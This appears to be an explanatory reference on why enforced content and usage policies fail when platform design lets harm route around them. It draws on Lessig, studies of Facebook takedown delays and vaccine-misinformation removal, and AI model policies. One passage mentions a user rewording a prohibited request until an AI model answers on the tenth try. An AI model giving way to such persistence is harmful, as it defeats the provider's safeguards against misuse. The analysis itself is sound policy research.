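# Why usage policies fail when deployment architecture routes around them

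## What is the difference between a usage policy and a deployment architecture?

Online platforms and AI companies publish rules on how people may use their services. Facebook forbids hate speech and incitement to violence. Anthropic forbids people to use its AI model, Claude, to write malware or design weapons. Companies enforce such rules by deleting posts, closing accounts and blocking requests. Harm can still reach people when a company does all of this competently, because the rules apply to particular posts or requests, while the design of the service determines how far a post spreads and what a person can do after a refusal. Researchers first measured this problem on social media. It now also arises with AI models, which companies offer through chat apps, through APIs (interfaces that let other software send requests to a model) and as agents that operate tools such as a web browser.

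A usage policy is a provider's rules on what people may use its service for. On social media, it is usually called a content policy. A deployment architecture is the structure through which people use the service: its account types, the links between accounts, and its features, defaults, interfaces and permissions.

When a Facebook page posts a claim the company prohibits, a moderator applying the rule can act on the post, the page, or the account of whoever runs the page. The architecture determines nearly everything else that happens to the post, including who can reach whom (a page has followers, and a follower may belong to groups), how fast the post moves through people's feeds, how many routes it can take, and what users see by default.

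A usage policy for an AI model usually governs requests. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, whether through Anthropic's own apps, its API, a cloud reseller or another company's product. Anthropic can enforce it by blocking a single output or by warning, slowing down, suspending or cutting off the account. The architecture determines whether the person has an account with Anthropic, how many requests can come in and how quickly, and whether the model can only answer in text or can also act on a website. Where people use the model also matters, because an image model behind an edit button on a social network, as with the chatbot Grok on X, gives people more power over one another than the same model in a private chat window.

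A usage policy and a deployment architecture can overlap, because a policy can include rules about architecture. OpenAI's *Usage policies* describes its rules as "just one way" of setting expectations within a wider system of safeguards. One of those rules requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

### Lessig's argument that code regulates

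The American law professor Lawrence Lessig did most to develop the idea that the design of a service governs behaviour as much as its rules do. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) argues that four things constrain what a person does: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Architecture means the physical world as people find it, including the built parts. Its online counterpart is code, the software and hardware that make a service what it is.

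His stock example is smoking. The law bars shops from selling cigarettes to minors, norms make a smoker ask before lighting up in someone else's car, and the price limits how much people buy. The cigarette itself also constrains the smoker, since nicotine makes it hard to stop and a strong smell limits where people can smoke. A government that wants less smoking can use any of these four constraints. It can ban smoking, pay for advertisements that make it shameful, tax it, or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine.

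The choice between law and architecture matters because they differ in cost and timing. Lessig (2006), in *Code version 2.0*, imagined a country with a car-radio theft problem. The country could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could lock each radio electronically to one car, so that a stolen radio would be useless. Either might stop the thefts, but the lock is cheaper and less barbaric. Architecture also constrains people at the time of the act ("one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on"), whereas a law threatens punishment afterward.

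Lessig's most relevant example is America Online (AOL), then a very large internet provider. AOL's written terms forbade offensive speech, and its staff enforced them. It also limited chat rooms to 23 people, and later to 36. No member could address all the others, so Lessig observed that members could hardly organise a protest against AOL's prices, even though no term of the contract forbade one. He wrote that when AOL wanted to change behaviour, it had to choose among rules, norms, prices and architecture, and that architecture would often make the most sense.

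A usage policy corresponds to rules, and a deployment architecture to what Lessig calls code. An automatic filter that blocks a request is also code in this sense, because it constrains immediately and punishes nobody. But it functions like a policy, since it judges items one at a time and leaves the structure around them unchanged. The distinction that matters here is therefore between controls on individual items and controls on the structure through which they move, and software can implement either.

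*Regulation by Software* disputes Lessig's treatment of software as a kind of physical architecture. The filter gives this objection some force, because a wall does not sort the people who reach it. Mayer-Schonberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, objected that Lessig sees social problems too much as a matter of individual market choices and so overrates transparency. Architecture can also affect people it should not. A speed bump slows drivers who would ignore a speed limit, but it also slows ambulances, as the online magazine Cato Unbound noted in introducing a debate on Lessig's book. Lessig himself worried that governments would hide their aims inside a design, and he accepted that people write code to get around code. These points do little to weaken the narrower claim needed here, that the effect of a rule depends on the structure in which somebody enforces it.

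### Four ways an enforced rule can fail

The following division is this reference's own. Real cases often fall under more than one heading.

1. The harmful item falls outside the rule. A platform bans false medical claims, say, and a true but freakish anecdote under an alarming headline frightens just as many people. Moderators could enforce the ban perfectly and never touch it.

2. Enforcement comes after the item has spread.

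3. Removal leaves other paths open. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) examined the "Great Ban" on the discussion site Reddit. Many toxic users left, and those who stayed posted less and were modestly less toxic. That looks like success, but the study warns that the people who left may have taken their behaviour to other sites. Paths can also stay open inside one service, which is the central issue with Facebook's policy on vaccine misinformation.

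4. Each item is permitted and the harm lies in the combination. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, as OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains it, covers "scaled campaign messaging". One leaflet may be harmless where ten thousand variants are a campaign, and a safeguard that examines single requests only ever meets one leaflet.

Late enforcement is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post would get 10,000 views over its lifetime, 9,000 of them on the first day. If the platform removes it on the third day, removal prevents at most 1,000 views. If the same post would instead get its 10,000 views evenly over 30 days, removal on the third day prevents at least 9,000. The rule and the moderators' speed are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how fast the feed spreads the post.

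Real Facebook posts behave much more like the fast one. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) tracked the public posts of 2,551 American news publishers and commentators around the Capitol riot of January 2021. The study measured engagement, the sum of reactions, comments and shares, because it had no figures for views. Ninety per cent of engagement came within 30 hours of posting. In the ordinary weeks before the riot, the median removed post had been up for about 21 hours. Using the typical engagement curve of surviving posts from the same page, the study estimated that removals prevented 21.2% of the removed posts' potential engagement. After Facebook announced stricter rules on January 11, it began deleting older material, and removals made more than 30 hours after posting prevented 0.6%.

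One weakness is that nobody outside Facebook could tell whether the company or the publisher had deleted a given post, though the patterns across publishers suggested that it was mostly the company. When the researchers tried their method on 10,000 posts that had stayed up, its total error was below 5%, so the estimate looks sound. If anything, it makes Facebook look better than it should, since a post may have stayed up for as much as a day after the researchers last saw it.

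In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than half a million removal records that five platforms had filed with the European Union for 2024, limited to content the platforms themselves had classed as illegal. The average delay between posting and removal was roughly 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. They then simulated posts spreading among some 10,000 accounts. Removal cut exposure to illegal content by about 95% or more when the average delay was under nine hours, and by about 60% when it was a day. Beyond 46 days, removal had no real effect on how much illegal content was in circulation. The model leaves out recommendations from accounts a user does not follow, so its feeds have fewer paths than real ones, but the results do show that removal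 can work very well. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti et al. (2026) likewise conclude from the wider literature that moderation reduces exposure to harmful content, by amounts that vary a good deal between platforms, and that even moderate delays take away much of the benefit.

### Why the number of removals does not measure harm prevented

In both versions of the invented example, the platform would report one removal. That count measures enforcement. The harm prevented is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the removal, and it varies enormously from post to post. In the ordinary weeks Goldstein and colleagues studied, 3,843 posts disappeared. The 61 that had gone viral made up under 2% of the removals but had drawn 44.8% of the engagement.

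Refusals by an AI model have the same defect. If a person asks for something prohibited and rewords the request until the tenth attempt succeeds, the log will show nine refusals even though the person got the answer. Some refusals also block harmless requests. Anthropic tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Structural controls may leave nothing to count, as when AOL's limit of 23 people prevented larger crowds without any removals.

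Facebook reasoned in *Hard Questions* (2018) that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in half an hour. It therefore estimates prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Reviewers label a sample of views, and if 20 in 10,000 show prohibited material, prevalence is 0.2%.

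Prevalence is a much better measure than a count of removals, and the two don't always move together. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped searching proactively for some kinds of violation. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported a significant drop in removals of hateful posts and small rises in the prevalence of violent content and harassment. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) described prevalence as largely unchanged for most problem areas.

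But Meta had also loosened its hate speech rules, and prevalence counts only what the current rules forbid, so a company can lower it by forbidding less. The measure therefore misses harmful content that the rules permit, as well as harm that arises from a combination of permitted items. It also misses content that moves to another service or into private messages, which the company excludes, according to Meta's *Prevalence*.

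### Failures of architecture and failures to enforce

Many failures happen because nobody removes content that breaks the company's rule, which has nothing to do with architecture. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) cites the 2021 disclosures of Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, as indicating that the company removed roughly 5% of hate speech. Facebook (2021) reported that its software found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user complained. Both figures can be true. If people post 2,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 100, 97 of which its software found first, its proactive rate is 97% but it has removed only 5% of the hate speech. Facebook conceded in the same post that the proactive rate does not show what its systems miss. The obvious fault is that the company was not applying its own rule, though redesigning groups or feeds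 might soften the failure.

The provider has failed to enforce its rule if applying it, exactly as written, to every item it covers would stop the harm. If the harm would continue, the fault lies in the rule's scope or in the architecture, and hiring more moderators will not fix it.

Late removal is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how fast we assume a provider can act. The platforms in the European records mostly reacted within a day of being notified, so Truong and colleagues concluded that much of the delay came before anyone had noticed the content. Better detection would help, and to that extent the delay is a failure to enforce. But detection can only help so much, because judging whether a post is unlawful also takes time, and platforms that face short deadlines and heavy fines tend to delete lawful posts to be safe. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law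 with such deadlines for that reason. When careful judgement takes a day and a post reaches most of its audience within a day, the remaining option is to change how fast posts travel, which Goldstein and colleagues recommended that researchers investigate.

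## Did removing vaccine misinformation from Facebook reduce engagement with it?

In late 2020 Facebook began removing vaccine misinformation that it had previously only made harder to find. On November 18 it took down Stop Mandatory Vaccination, an antivaccine page with more than 360,000 members, for breaking its rules on the QAnon conspiracy theory. On December 3 it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, along with accounts that kept posting them. On February 8, 2021 it extended the ban to misinformation about vaccines in general.

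In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) examined the following 15 months. They concluded that Facebook had removed antivaccine content without reducing overall engagement with it, and that the platform's architecture explained why. The evidence on engagement is much better for Facebook groups than for pages, and the architectural explanation remains mostly a hypothesis.

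### How the study estimated the effect

The researchers collected posts through CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool for tracking public content. On November 15, 2020, three days before the first big removal, they searched for English-language pages and groups that posted mainly about vaccines. To qualify, a page or group needed "vacc" or "vax" in at least a fifth of its recent posts. Two of the researchers classified each one by its stance. The team followed the resulting 216 pages (114 antivaccine, 102 provaccine) and 100 groups (92 antivaccine, only 8 provaccine) until February 28, 2022. They analysed pages and groups separately because only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group.

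The study used a comparative interrupted time series because interest in vaccines was changing the whole time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been of little use.

The researchers first estimated what would have happened without the policy by fitting a model to the weekly figures for the year before November 15, 2020, and running it forward. The model predicts each week's figure from the preceding weeks and from its own recent errors. They simulated 1,000 forecasts, averaged each over the period after the cut-off, and compared these averages with the actual average. The result is a ratio of actual to forecast, where 1 means the figures matched the earlier trend and 0.5 means they were half what the trend implied.

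The second step repeats the calculation for provaccine pages and groups, which the policy did not target but which the same news should affect. Dividing the antivaccine ratio by the provaccine ratio then removes the effect of whatever influenced both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that antivaccine posts were at 0.5 of their trend and provaccine posts at 0.8. Something other than the policy was presumably reducing all posts about vaccines, so the estimate of the policy's effect is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, rather than 0.5.

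The result depends on the assumptions that the earlier trend is a fair guide to the next 15 months and that outside events affect both camps in the same proportion.

### Posts and engagement against the earlier trend

By the end of the study, 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages and 28 of the 92 antivaccine groups were no longer on Facebook, along with 12 provaccine pages and 3 of the 8 provaccine groups. The table shows the ratios that Broniatowski and colleagues estimated, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

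| | Antivaccine, against own trend | Provaccine, against own trend | Antivaccine relative to provaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in pages | 0.49 (0.45–0.53) | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 0.68 (0.61–0.76) |
| Engagement in pages | 0.73 (0.28–1.90) | 0.78 (0.69–0.88) | 0.94 (0.36–2.45) |
| Posts in groups | 0.32 (0.27–0.38) | 1.15 (0.92–1.45) | 0.28 (0.21–0.37) |
| Engagement in groups | 1.33 (1.05–1.69) | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) | 1.22 (0.94–1.56) |

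After the removals, Facebook pages had half as many antivaccine posts as the trend predicted, and groups had a third as many. Engagement did not clearly fall. The estimates are a drop of about a quarter in pages, with a very wide uncertainty interval, and a rise of a third in groups.

The figures for posts compare actual counts with projected ones, so a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that posting fell. The study's totals work out to about 1,660 posts a week on antivaccine pages before the cut-off and 1,640 after it. In antivaccine groups, the weekly number rose from about 3,110 to 3,450. The researchers divided each week's count by the number of pages or groups, but they got similar results without that adjustment. The low ratios must therefore mostly reflect growth that the model projected but that didn't happen.

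That growth might well have happened even if Facebook had done nothing, since vaccines were about to arrive. But a year of data is not much to base a 15-month forecast on. The sample may also have made the trend steeper, because the researchers chose pages and groups that were actively discussing vaccines in autumn 2020. They would have left out a group that peaked in the spring and then went quiet.

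The trend in engagement may have sloped the other way. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier preprint on largely the same data, noted that weekly engagement tended to decline over time, perhaps because of Facebook's earlier, milder measures. If the projection for groups also sloped downward, engagement a third above that projection was not necessarily a third above its 2020 level.

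Dividing engagement by posts gives some idea of how much engagement the remaining posts drew. In pages, the average remaining post drew about 1.5 times the engagement expected from the two trends (0.73 ÷ 0.49). In groups, it drew about 4.2 times as much as expected (1.33 ÷ 0.32). These ratios are rough because the researchers modelled posts and engagement separately, and the interval for engagement alone puts the pages ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 3.9.

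A high ratio also doesn't prove that readers moved from deleted posts to surviving ones. Suppose a group has ten posts, seven with 1 reaction each and three with 100 each. If Facebook deletes the seven, posts fall by 70% and engagement by about 2%, so the average engagement per post more than triples even though no readers have moved. Engagement on Facebook is that lopsided, as Goldstein and colleagues showed when they tracked removals around the Capitol riot.

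The preprint reported a more definite result for pages, a statistically significant 37% fall in engagement. It estimated a 52% rise for groups. The two estimates for pages are fairly close (0.63 of trend in the preprint and 0.73 in the published article), but the tests differ. The preprint tested whether the weekly figures as a whole differed from the projection. The published article tested whether their average did, using the spread of the simulated forecasts to judge how much an average could differ by chance. The later test more directly measures whether the policy reduced engagement, and its result is less certain.

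The preprint also split engagement by type. On antivaccine pages, shares fell by 74%, comments by 49% and reactions ("likes" and their variants) by 28%. In antivaccine groups, comments fell by 82% while reactions rose by 83%, and shares showed no significant change. Sharing is how a post reaches people who don't already follow the page, so the fall in shares from pages may mean the policy did some good that the totals don't show. However, the published article reports that its main results largely held when the researchers analysed each type of engagement separately.

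In July 2021 the researchers drew a second sample to catch pages and groups that had formed since the first. It contained 47 antivaccine groups that were not in the first sample, and the researchers found no posts from before the cut-off for 19 of them. Engagement in the second sample of groups was comparable to levels before the policy. This is consistent with people having moved to new groups, but the sample was limited to groups active in July 2021, so it would show high engagement that month even if people had not moved.

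### What the remaining posts contained

Steady engagement would matter less if Facebook had deleted the worst material and left milder scepticism. To check whether it had, Broniatowski and colleagues sorted the posts into 61 topics using a topic model, a program that groups words that often occur together. Three of the researchers then judged which topics Facebook's rules potentially prohibited.

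Several of those topics grew on antivaccine pages. The odds that a post discussed severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines rose to 1.41 times the trend (1.05 to 1.90), compared with 1.23 times for reports of hospitalisation and death (1.09 to 1.38) and 1.32 times for alternative medicine (1.28 to 1.35). Conspiracy theories declined as a share of posts. Some prohibited topics also grew in antivaccine groups, but they grew more in provaccine groups, so the researchers did not attribute that growth to the policy.

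On November 2, 2023, the journal corrected the interval for hospitalisation and death from "1.80 to 1.38" to "1.09 to 1.38". The correction did not change any estimates or conclusions.

A topic is a coarse measure of misinformation, because a true account of a rare side effect and an invented death can fall under the same one. Reports of reactions to COVID-19 vaccines were also bound to increase once vaccination began. The preprint found that the topic grew on average 16% more on antivaccine pages than on provaccine pages, so the news alone does not seem to explain all of the growth. The published article suggests that administrators favoured claims too new for anyone to have debunked. If so, the rule was too narrow, because moderators working from a list of known falsehoods would miss those claims.

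Posts also linked to material outside Facebook, which Facebook's moderators cannot remove. In antivaccine groups, the odds that a post linked to a site with a poor record for accuracy rose to 1.21 times the trend (1.02 to 1.42). On pages, such links did not change overall, but engagement with posts containing them rose to 2.69 times the trend (2.22 to 3.27). Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, three platforms with looser rules, roughly tripled on pages and in groups.

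That last increase can't be attributed entirely to Facebook's policy. YouTube began removing COVID-19 misinformation in October 2020 and Twitter in March 2021, and people whose videos YouTube had deleted had good reason to upload them to Rumble and link to them there. The links do show a route to misinformation that Facebook could not close by deleting posts, because the material was hosted elsewhere. Facebook could have blocked the links, and the researchers speculate that it began targeting them in September 2021, when low-credibility links in pages dropped just after a whistleblower's disclosures about the company.

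The harm to provaccine content is harder to establish. Posts in provaccine pages fell to 0.72 of trend, and according to the study's abstract, Facebook removed provaccine content too. Facebook may have mistakenly removed some of the 12 provaccine pages that disappeared. But the comparative method attributes a fall in provaccine posts to outside events, which cannot explain the whole fall if the policy caused part of it. Broniatowski and colleagues acknowledge both explanations. If the policy did reduce provaccine posts, provaccine pages are a poor control, and the relative figure of 0.68 understates how much the policy reduced antivaccine posts.

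### Pages, groups and the newsfeed

Broniatowski and colleagues describe Facebook as a layered hierarchy, a structure of ordered levels with links between and within them. Pages are at the top and can administer groups, which are in the middle. Users' newsfeeds are at the bottom and draw on both. According to engineering theory, such a structure is flexible, meaning that when one path disappears, people can easily find or make another without changing the overall design. The researchers looked for evidence of this flexibility at each level.

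Administrators of antivaccine pages often linked to one another's pages, so a follower of one could easily find the others. After the cut-off, the odds that a post contained such a link fell to 0.30 times the odds expected from the trend (0.25 to 0.36). The researchers gave Facebook little credit for this, because the fall was not significant relative to provaccine pages and the remaining links still connected the antivaccine pages in a single cluster.

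Neither reason is very convincing. The provaccine estimate was so imprecise, with an interval from 0.10 to 10.47, that hardly any difference could have been significant. A cluster also counts as connected if a single chain of links joins its members, even if almost nobody follows the chain. The same table shows that engagement with posts containing these links fell to 0.10 of trend (0.08 to 0.14), a significant drop relative to provaccine pages. The pages stayed connected, but people seem to have used the links much less. The preprint had called the network of pages "self-healing" because the share of links was back at its projected level by June 2021, which fits poorly with the published average of 0.30.

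Groups gave people another way around removals, because deleting one post leaves copies of the same link in other groups. To detect coordination, the researchers measured the time between successive posts of the same link in a large sample of public Facebook posts. The gaps fitted a mixture of two patterns, with averages of about 10 seconds and about 227 seconds. A gap under 33 seconds more likely belonged to the faster pattern. Uncoordinated posts would be that close together about 13% of the time, so the researchers counted two pages or groups as coordinated if they posted the same links within 33 seconds of each other significantly more often than that.

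Near-simultaneous posting among antivaccine pages and groups fell to 0.41 of trend (0.37 to 0.46), and the coordinated network broke into separate pieces. New groups then formed and rejoined the pieces. In the preprint, coordination was back at its projected level by January 2022. This is the study's best evidence that people rebuilt connections that Facebook had cut, but it comes from a network diagram that does not show how many people the rebuilt links reached. There was no provaccine comparison, because provaccine pages and groups had shown no coordination for several months of 2020. Quick posting also doesn't have to involve deception, since one member can paste a link into five groups in half a minute.

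The evidence on the newsfeed is the weakest. Facebook reportedly ranks posts partly by a weighted sum of their reactions, and in September 2020 it cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero because angry reactions tended to accompany misinformation and toxic posts. Afterward, the odds of an angry reaction fell to 0.49 times the trend in antivaccine pages (0.47 to 0.52) and 0.54 times in antivaccine groups (0.49 to 0.59). The odds of all other reactions, which still counted towards ranking, rose to 1.43 and 1.30 times the trend. Broniatowski and colleagues infer that antivaccine users had found a way around the change by choosing posts that provoked other emotions, such as sadness.

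They could not see anyone's newsfeed, so they inferred the ranking from the reactions. Several other things could produce the same pattern:

- Fewer angry reactions are what Facebook would get if its change worked and people saw fewer enraging posts. Against this, angry reactions in provaccine groups rose to 1.77 of trend, which a general change in the feed would not explain.
- The subject matter changed. Stories of deaths after vaccination attract "sad" reactions, as the preprint found, whatever the weights are.
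- The researchers counted each reaction as a share of all engagement, including comments. If comments in groups fell by 82%, the share of the other reactions would rise even if nobody reacted any differently.

The timing is also awkward. Facebook changed the weight two months before the study's cut-off, so the trend already included some of its effect. The Washington Post article that the researchers cite for the change appeared in October 2021. Before then, administrators would mostly have had to infer the change from which of their posts did well. They may have done so, but the study has no direct evidence of it.

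### How firm is the finding on engagement?

The study can't show whether the policy worked for pages, because the interval of 0.28 to 1.90 is compatible with both a 72% fall and a 90% rise. In GW Today's *Facebook's Design Makes It Unable to Control Misinformation* (2023), published by the researchers' university, one of the researchers described people as "equally likely to engage with vaccine misinformation before and after" the removals. The study did not establish this. It detected no difference for pages, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a very large one.

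The result for groups is stronger. The whole interval is above 1 when measured against their own trend, and its lower end is 0.94 relative to provaccine groups. So removal seems unlikely to have caused a large fall in engagement with these groups. It is much less certain that removal caused a rise, because the rise was not significant relative to provaccine groups, and that comparison depends on just eight provaccine groups, three of which disappeared during the study.

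The arrival of the vaccines is a more serious problem. The first ones became available in December 2020, the month of Facebook's announcement, and no statistical method can fully separate the effects of two simultaneous events. The provaccine comparison helps only if the rollout increased interest equally on both sides, and it may not have. People nervous about a new vaccine had a sudden reason to read antivaccine groups, while the preprint describes new provaccine groups forming to help people find appointments. If the rollout raised antivaccine engagement more, Facebook's removals may have prevented a larger surge, and the study would wrongly show no effect. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a later study with the same design, states that its estimates are causal only under an assumption about other events of those months.

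Missing data, on the other hand, probably make the policy look more effective than it was. The study covers only public pages and groups, and five of the antivaccine groups switched from public to private. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, told Hendrix (2022, *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation produced only temporary progress*) that without Facebook's own data it would be hard to tell how much activity had moved to private groups or other channels. Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory had seen antivaccine talk move from dedicated groups to general right-wing ones. Most such groups would not have met the study's requirement that a fifth of posts mention vaccines. If much of the activity moved to these places, total engagement was higher than the study measured, and the policy reduced it even less.

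Engagement is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it includes comments that refute a post and misses people who silently read and believe it. Follower counts give a better picture of the effect of removal. *COVID vaccine stigma*, a study of posts about the vaccines, counted 71 antivaccine Facebook pages from before the removals, with an average of 17,947 followers. By the time of writing, 51 antivaccine pages remained, with an average of 7,831. The total fell from about 1.27 million followers to 0.4 million, counting someone who follows two pages twice. Facebook had evidently lost some of its largest antivaccine pages. Their followers could look for other pages or groups to join, but some presumably didn't.

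Even if engagement did hold up, architecture would be only one possible reason. The simplest alternative is that people badly wanted the material. Broniatowski and colleagues think both were necessary, because people who want the material still need a way to reach it. They supported this with a simulation in which moderators delete posts and some of the engagement those posts would have received moves to the posts that remain. The simulation matched the real data best when removals shifted demand to other pages and groups without reducing it. The match shows that this account is possible, but it is weak evidence that demand actually shifted, because they built that shift into the simulation's rules.

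The study did not compare different architectures. Facebook had pages, groups and a ranked newsfeed both before and after the policy, so the data cannot show whether, for example, a Facebook without groups would have done better. The researchers' proposal that platforms should follow something like building codes therefore goes well beyond what they measured.

### Facebook's softer policy of 2019

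Facebook tried a structural change before mass removal. It left antivaccine posts up but announced on March 7, 2019 that it would rank antivaccine pages and groups lower in the newsfeed and in search, stop recommending them, reject advertisements containing vaccine misinformation, and show banners that pointed to health authorities.

In *The impact of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policy on user endorsements*, Gu, Dor and colleagues (2022) examined about six months on either side of that date. The team overlapped with the one that studied the removals. They estimated how far likes per post departed from their earlier trend, using some 90,000 posts from 106 antivaccine and 66 provaccine pages. Antivaccine posts received about 23 fewer likes than the trend implied, against an average of 65. Per 1,000 subscribers, the fall was 0.74 likes, against an average of 2.9. The researchers reported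 no effect for provaccine pages. They concluded that the policy had moderately reduced endorsement of antivaccine content, and that platforms can limit such content's popularity by reducing its reach.

Provaccine posts lost 0.70 likes per 1,000 subscribers, almost exactly as many as antivaccine posts, so the results don't show that downranking worked where removal failed. The provaccine estimate was not significant only because it was less precise. In raw likes, the provaccine drop was larger than the antivaccine one, at 52 per post, and the results table marks it as significant. If Gu and colleagues had subtracted one change from the other, as the later study did, they would have found almost no difference per 1,000 subscribers. The policy may have reduced likes on both sides, or something else may have reduced likes on all these pages.

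The fall is again relative to a rising trend. The average antivaccine post got 64 likes before the policy and 66 after it. The headline estimates are for the average day in the sample, only about three weeks after the announcement. The data were collected in late 2020, when some antivaccine pages, including Stop Mandatory Vaccination, had already disappeared, so the results apply to the pages that remained.

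The two studies also measured different things. One counted likes per post on pages, and the other counted total weekly engagement on pages and in groups. A policy could easily lower likes per post without changing total engagement if administrators posted more. Gu and colleagues' result is compatible with a useful effect of downranking, but it gives no good reason to think downranking works better than removal.

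## How did groups, recommendations and resharing spread content that the rules missed?

Broniatowski and colleagues could not observe Facebook's newsfeed, so they had to guess how it treated antivaccine posts. There is better evidence on other topics, from outside researchers who tracked posts or tested headlines and from Facebook's own analysts, whose reports became public only because employees leaked them.

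### Posts that spread faster than Facebook removed them

Goldstein and colleagues estimated that removals in the weeks before the Capitol riot prevented only about a fifth of the removed posts' potential engagement. Facebook publishes no list of deleted posts, so the reliability of this estimate depends on how they detected removals. They used data that another team had collected through CrowdTangle. Every day, one program looked for new posts from the 2,551 publishers, and a second updated the engagement figures for at least two weeks of older posts. Deleted posts disappear from CrowdTangle, so the researchers counted a post as removed if it dropped out of the daily check and was still missing in September 2021. They dated the removal to when the post was last seen. They found 10,811 such posts from a period of about a month.

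Only one publisher is known to have deleted its own posts, a charity that takes them down when missing children are found. Those posts had stayed up for 7.3 days on average. Most of the other removed posts disappeared much sooner, which supports the view that Facebook deleted them.

A program that checks once a day also misses many posts that last less than a day. If Facebook deleted a post six hours after publication, a daily check had about a one in four chance of catching it, so roughly three-quarters of such posts would never have entered the data. The researchers also could not count posts that Facebook's filters blocked before publication, and Facebook says it deletes up to 90% of violating content before anyone is likely to have seen it. The estimate therefore covers only posts that got past the fastest part of Facebook's enforcement, which makes Facebook look worse than it should,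 perhaps by much more than the uncertain removal times make it look better.

The study called those posts viral if they drew at least 14,600 reactions, comments and shares. Viral posts gather engagement for longer than ordinary ones. Within a day, 55% of them had reached four-fifths of their total, compared with 78% of ordinary posts. Removal should therefore have prevented a larger share of their engagement, but Facebook took longer to remove them, an average of 31 hours against about 24 for all removed posts, and the share prevented was almost the same (22.0% for viral posts and 20.5% for the rest). In the hour before the typical removal, a viral post gained 1,583 engagements and an ordinary post gained 7.5, so removing one viral post an hour sooner would have prevented about as much engagement as removing 200 ordinary posts an hour sooner.

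On January 11, five days after the riot, Facebook announced stricter rules banning content that contained the phrase "Stop the Steal", the slogan of Donald Trump's supporters who claimed he had won the 2020 election. Removals rose from 183 a day in the ordinary weeks to 575 a day. About a thousand of the removed posts were more than 30 hours old (the paper gives both 995 and 1,075). These posts had already drawn over 2 million engagements, so deleting them prevented almost no further engagement.

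Some of these posts had probably broken no rule when they appeared, so faster moderators would not necessarily have helped. On one page, I Love My Freedom, posts that later disappeared accounted for 91.5% of engagement. Most of that engagement was on posts removed after the announcement, with an average delay of 8.5 days. Companies often write rules in response to events, and if posts reach their audience within 30 hours, a new rule will come too late for the posts that prompted it.

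Goldstein and colleagues suggested that Facebook slow the spread of new posts and have people review those that seem likely to go viral before they do. Reviewing these publishers' posts this way looks manageable. In three weeks, 9,768 of their posts went viral, or about 465 a day. Facebook would have to review more than that because its predictions would be imperfect, but far fewer than the roughly 64,000 posts these publishers put out each day.

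### Accurate stories that discouraged vaccination

Acting faster or adding reviewers would not stop a post that the rules allow. In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand compared COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook that outside fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with sceptical stories that nobody had flagged. The unflagged stories did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*.

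To get this figure, the researchers defined a story's impact as its exposure multiplied by its persuasive effect:

total impact = sum over all stories of (views × change in vaccination intention per view)

The team took view counts from Facebook's data. To measure persuasive effect, they tested 130 headlines in experiments and recorded how each changed people's stated intention to get vaccinated (MIT Sloan, 2024). The best predictor of this effect was how strongly a story implied that vaccines endanger health. VaccineNation noted that this held whether or not the headline was false. The researchers then used machine learning to predict the effects of more than 13,000 stories, multiplied each story's predicted effect by its views, and added up the results.

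Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flagged hoax lowers intention by 1 percentage point in each of 1 million viewers, and a true but alarming story lowers it by 0.2 points in each of 50 million. The true story has ten times the total impact, even though the hoax is five times as persuasive per viewer.

In the real data, flagged stories did more harm per view, but few people saw them. More than 50 million Facebook users, over a fifth of those in the United States, saw a single *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. In *Study*, its report on the paper, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre (CIDRAP) put that at more than six times the views of all flagged content combined.

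Disabled World's *Unflagged Vaccine-Skeptical Stories Did More Harm Than Fakes* (2024) reports that the unflagged sceptical stories lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.3 percentage points in total. The flagged stories had 1/46 of that effect, or about 0.05 points. In a calculation they called exploratory, Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content.

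The estimates of 2.3 points and 3 million people need strong assumptions:

- A headline in a feed has to affect people as much as a headline in a survey, where participants are paying attention.
- The effects have to add up, so that a fifth alarming story moves someone as much as the first did.
- Stated intentions have to turn into vaccinations at a known rate.
- People who saw a story on Facebook must not have been going to see it elsewhere. This is doubtful for a widely reported death.

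The 46-fold ratio between unflagged and flagged stories is more reliable than the 2.3-point estimate, because many errors affect both kinds of story equally and cancel out. If headlines in a survey are twice as persuasive as headlines in a feed, the 2.3 points should be 1.15, but the ratio is still 46. Only an error that applied mainly to one kind of story would change the ratio. Diminishing returns might do so, since people saw far more unflagged stories, but the effect would have to be enormous to close the gap.

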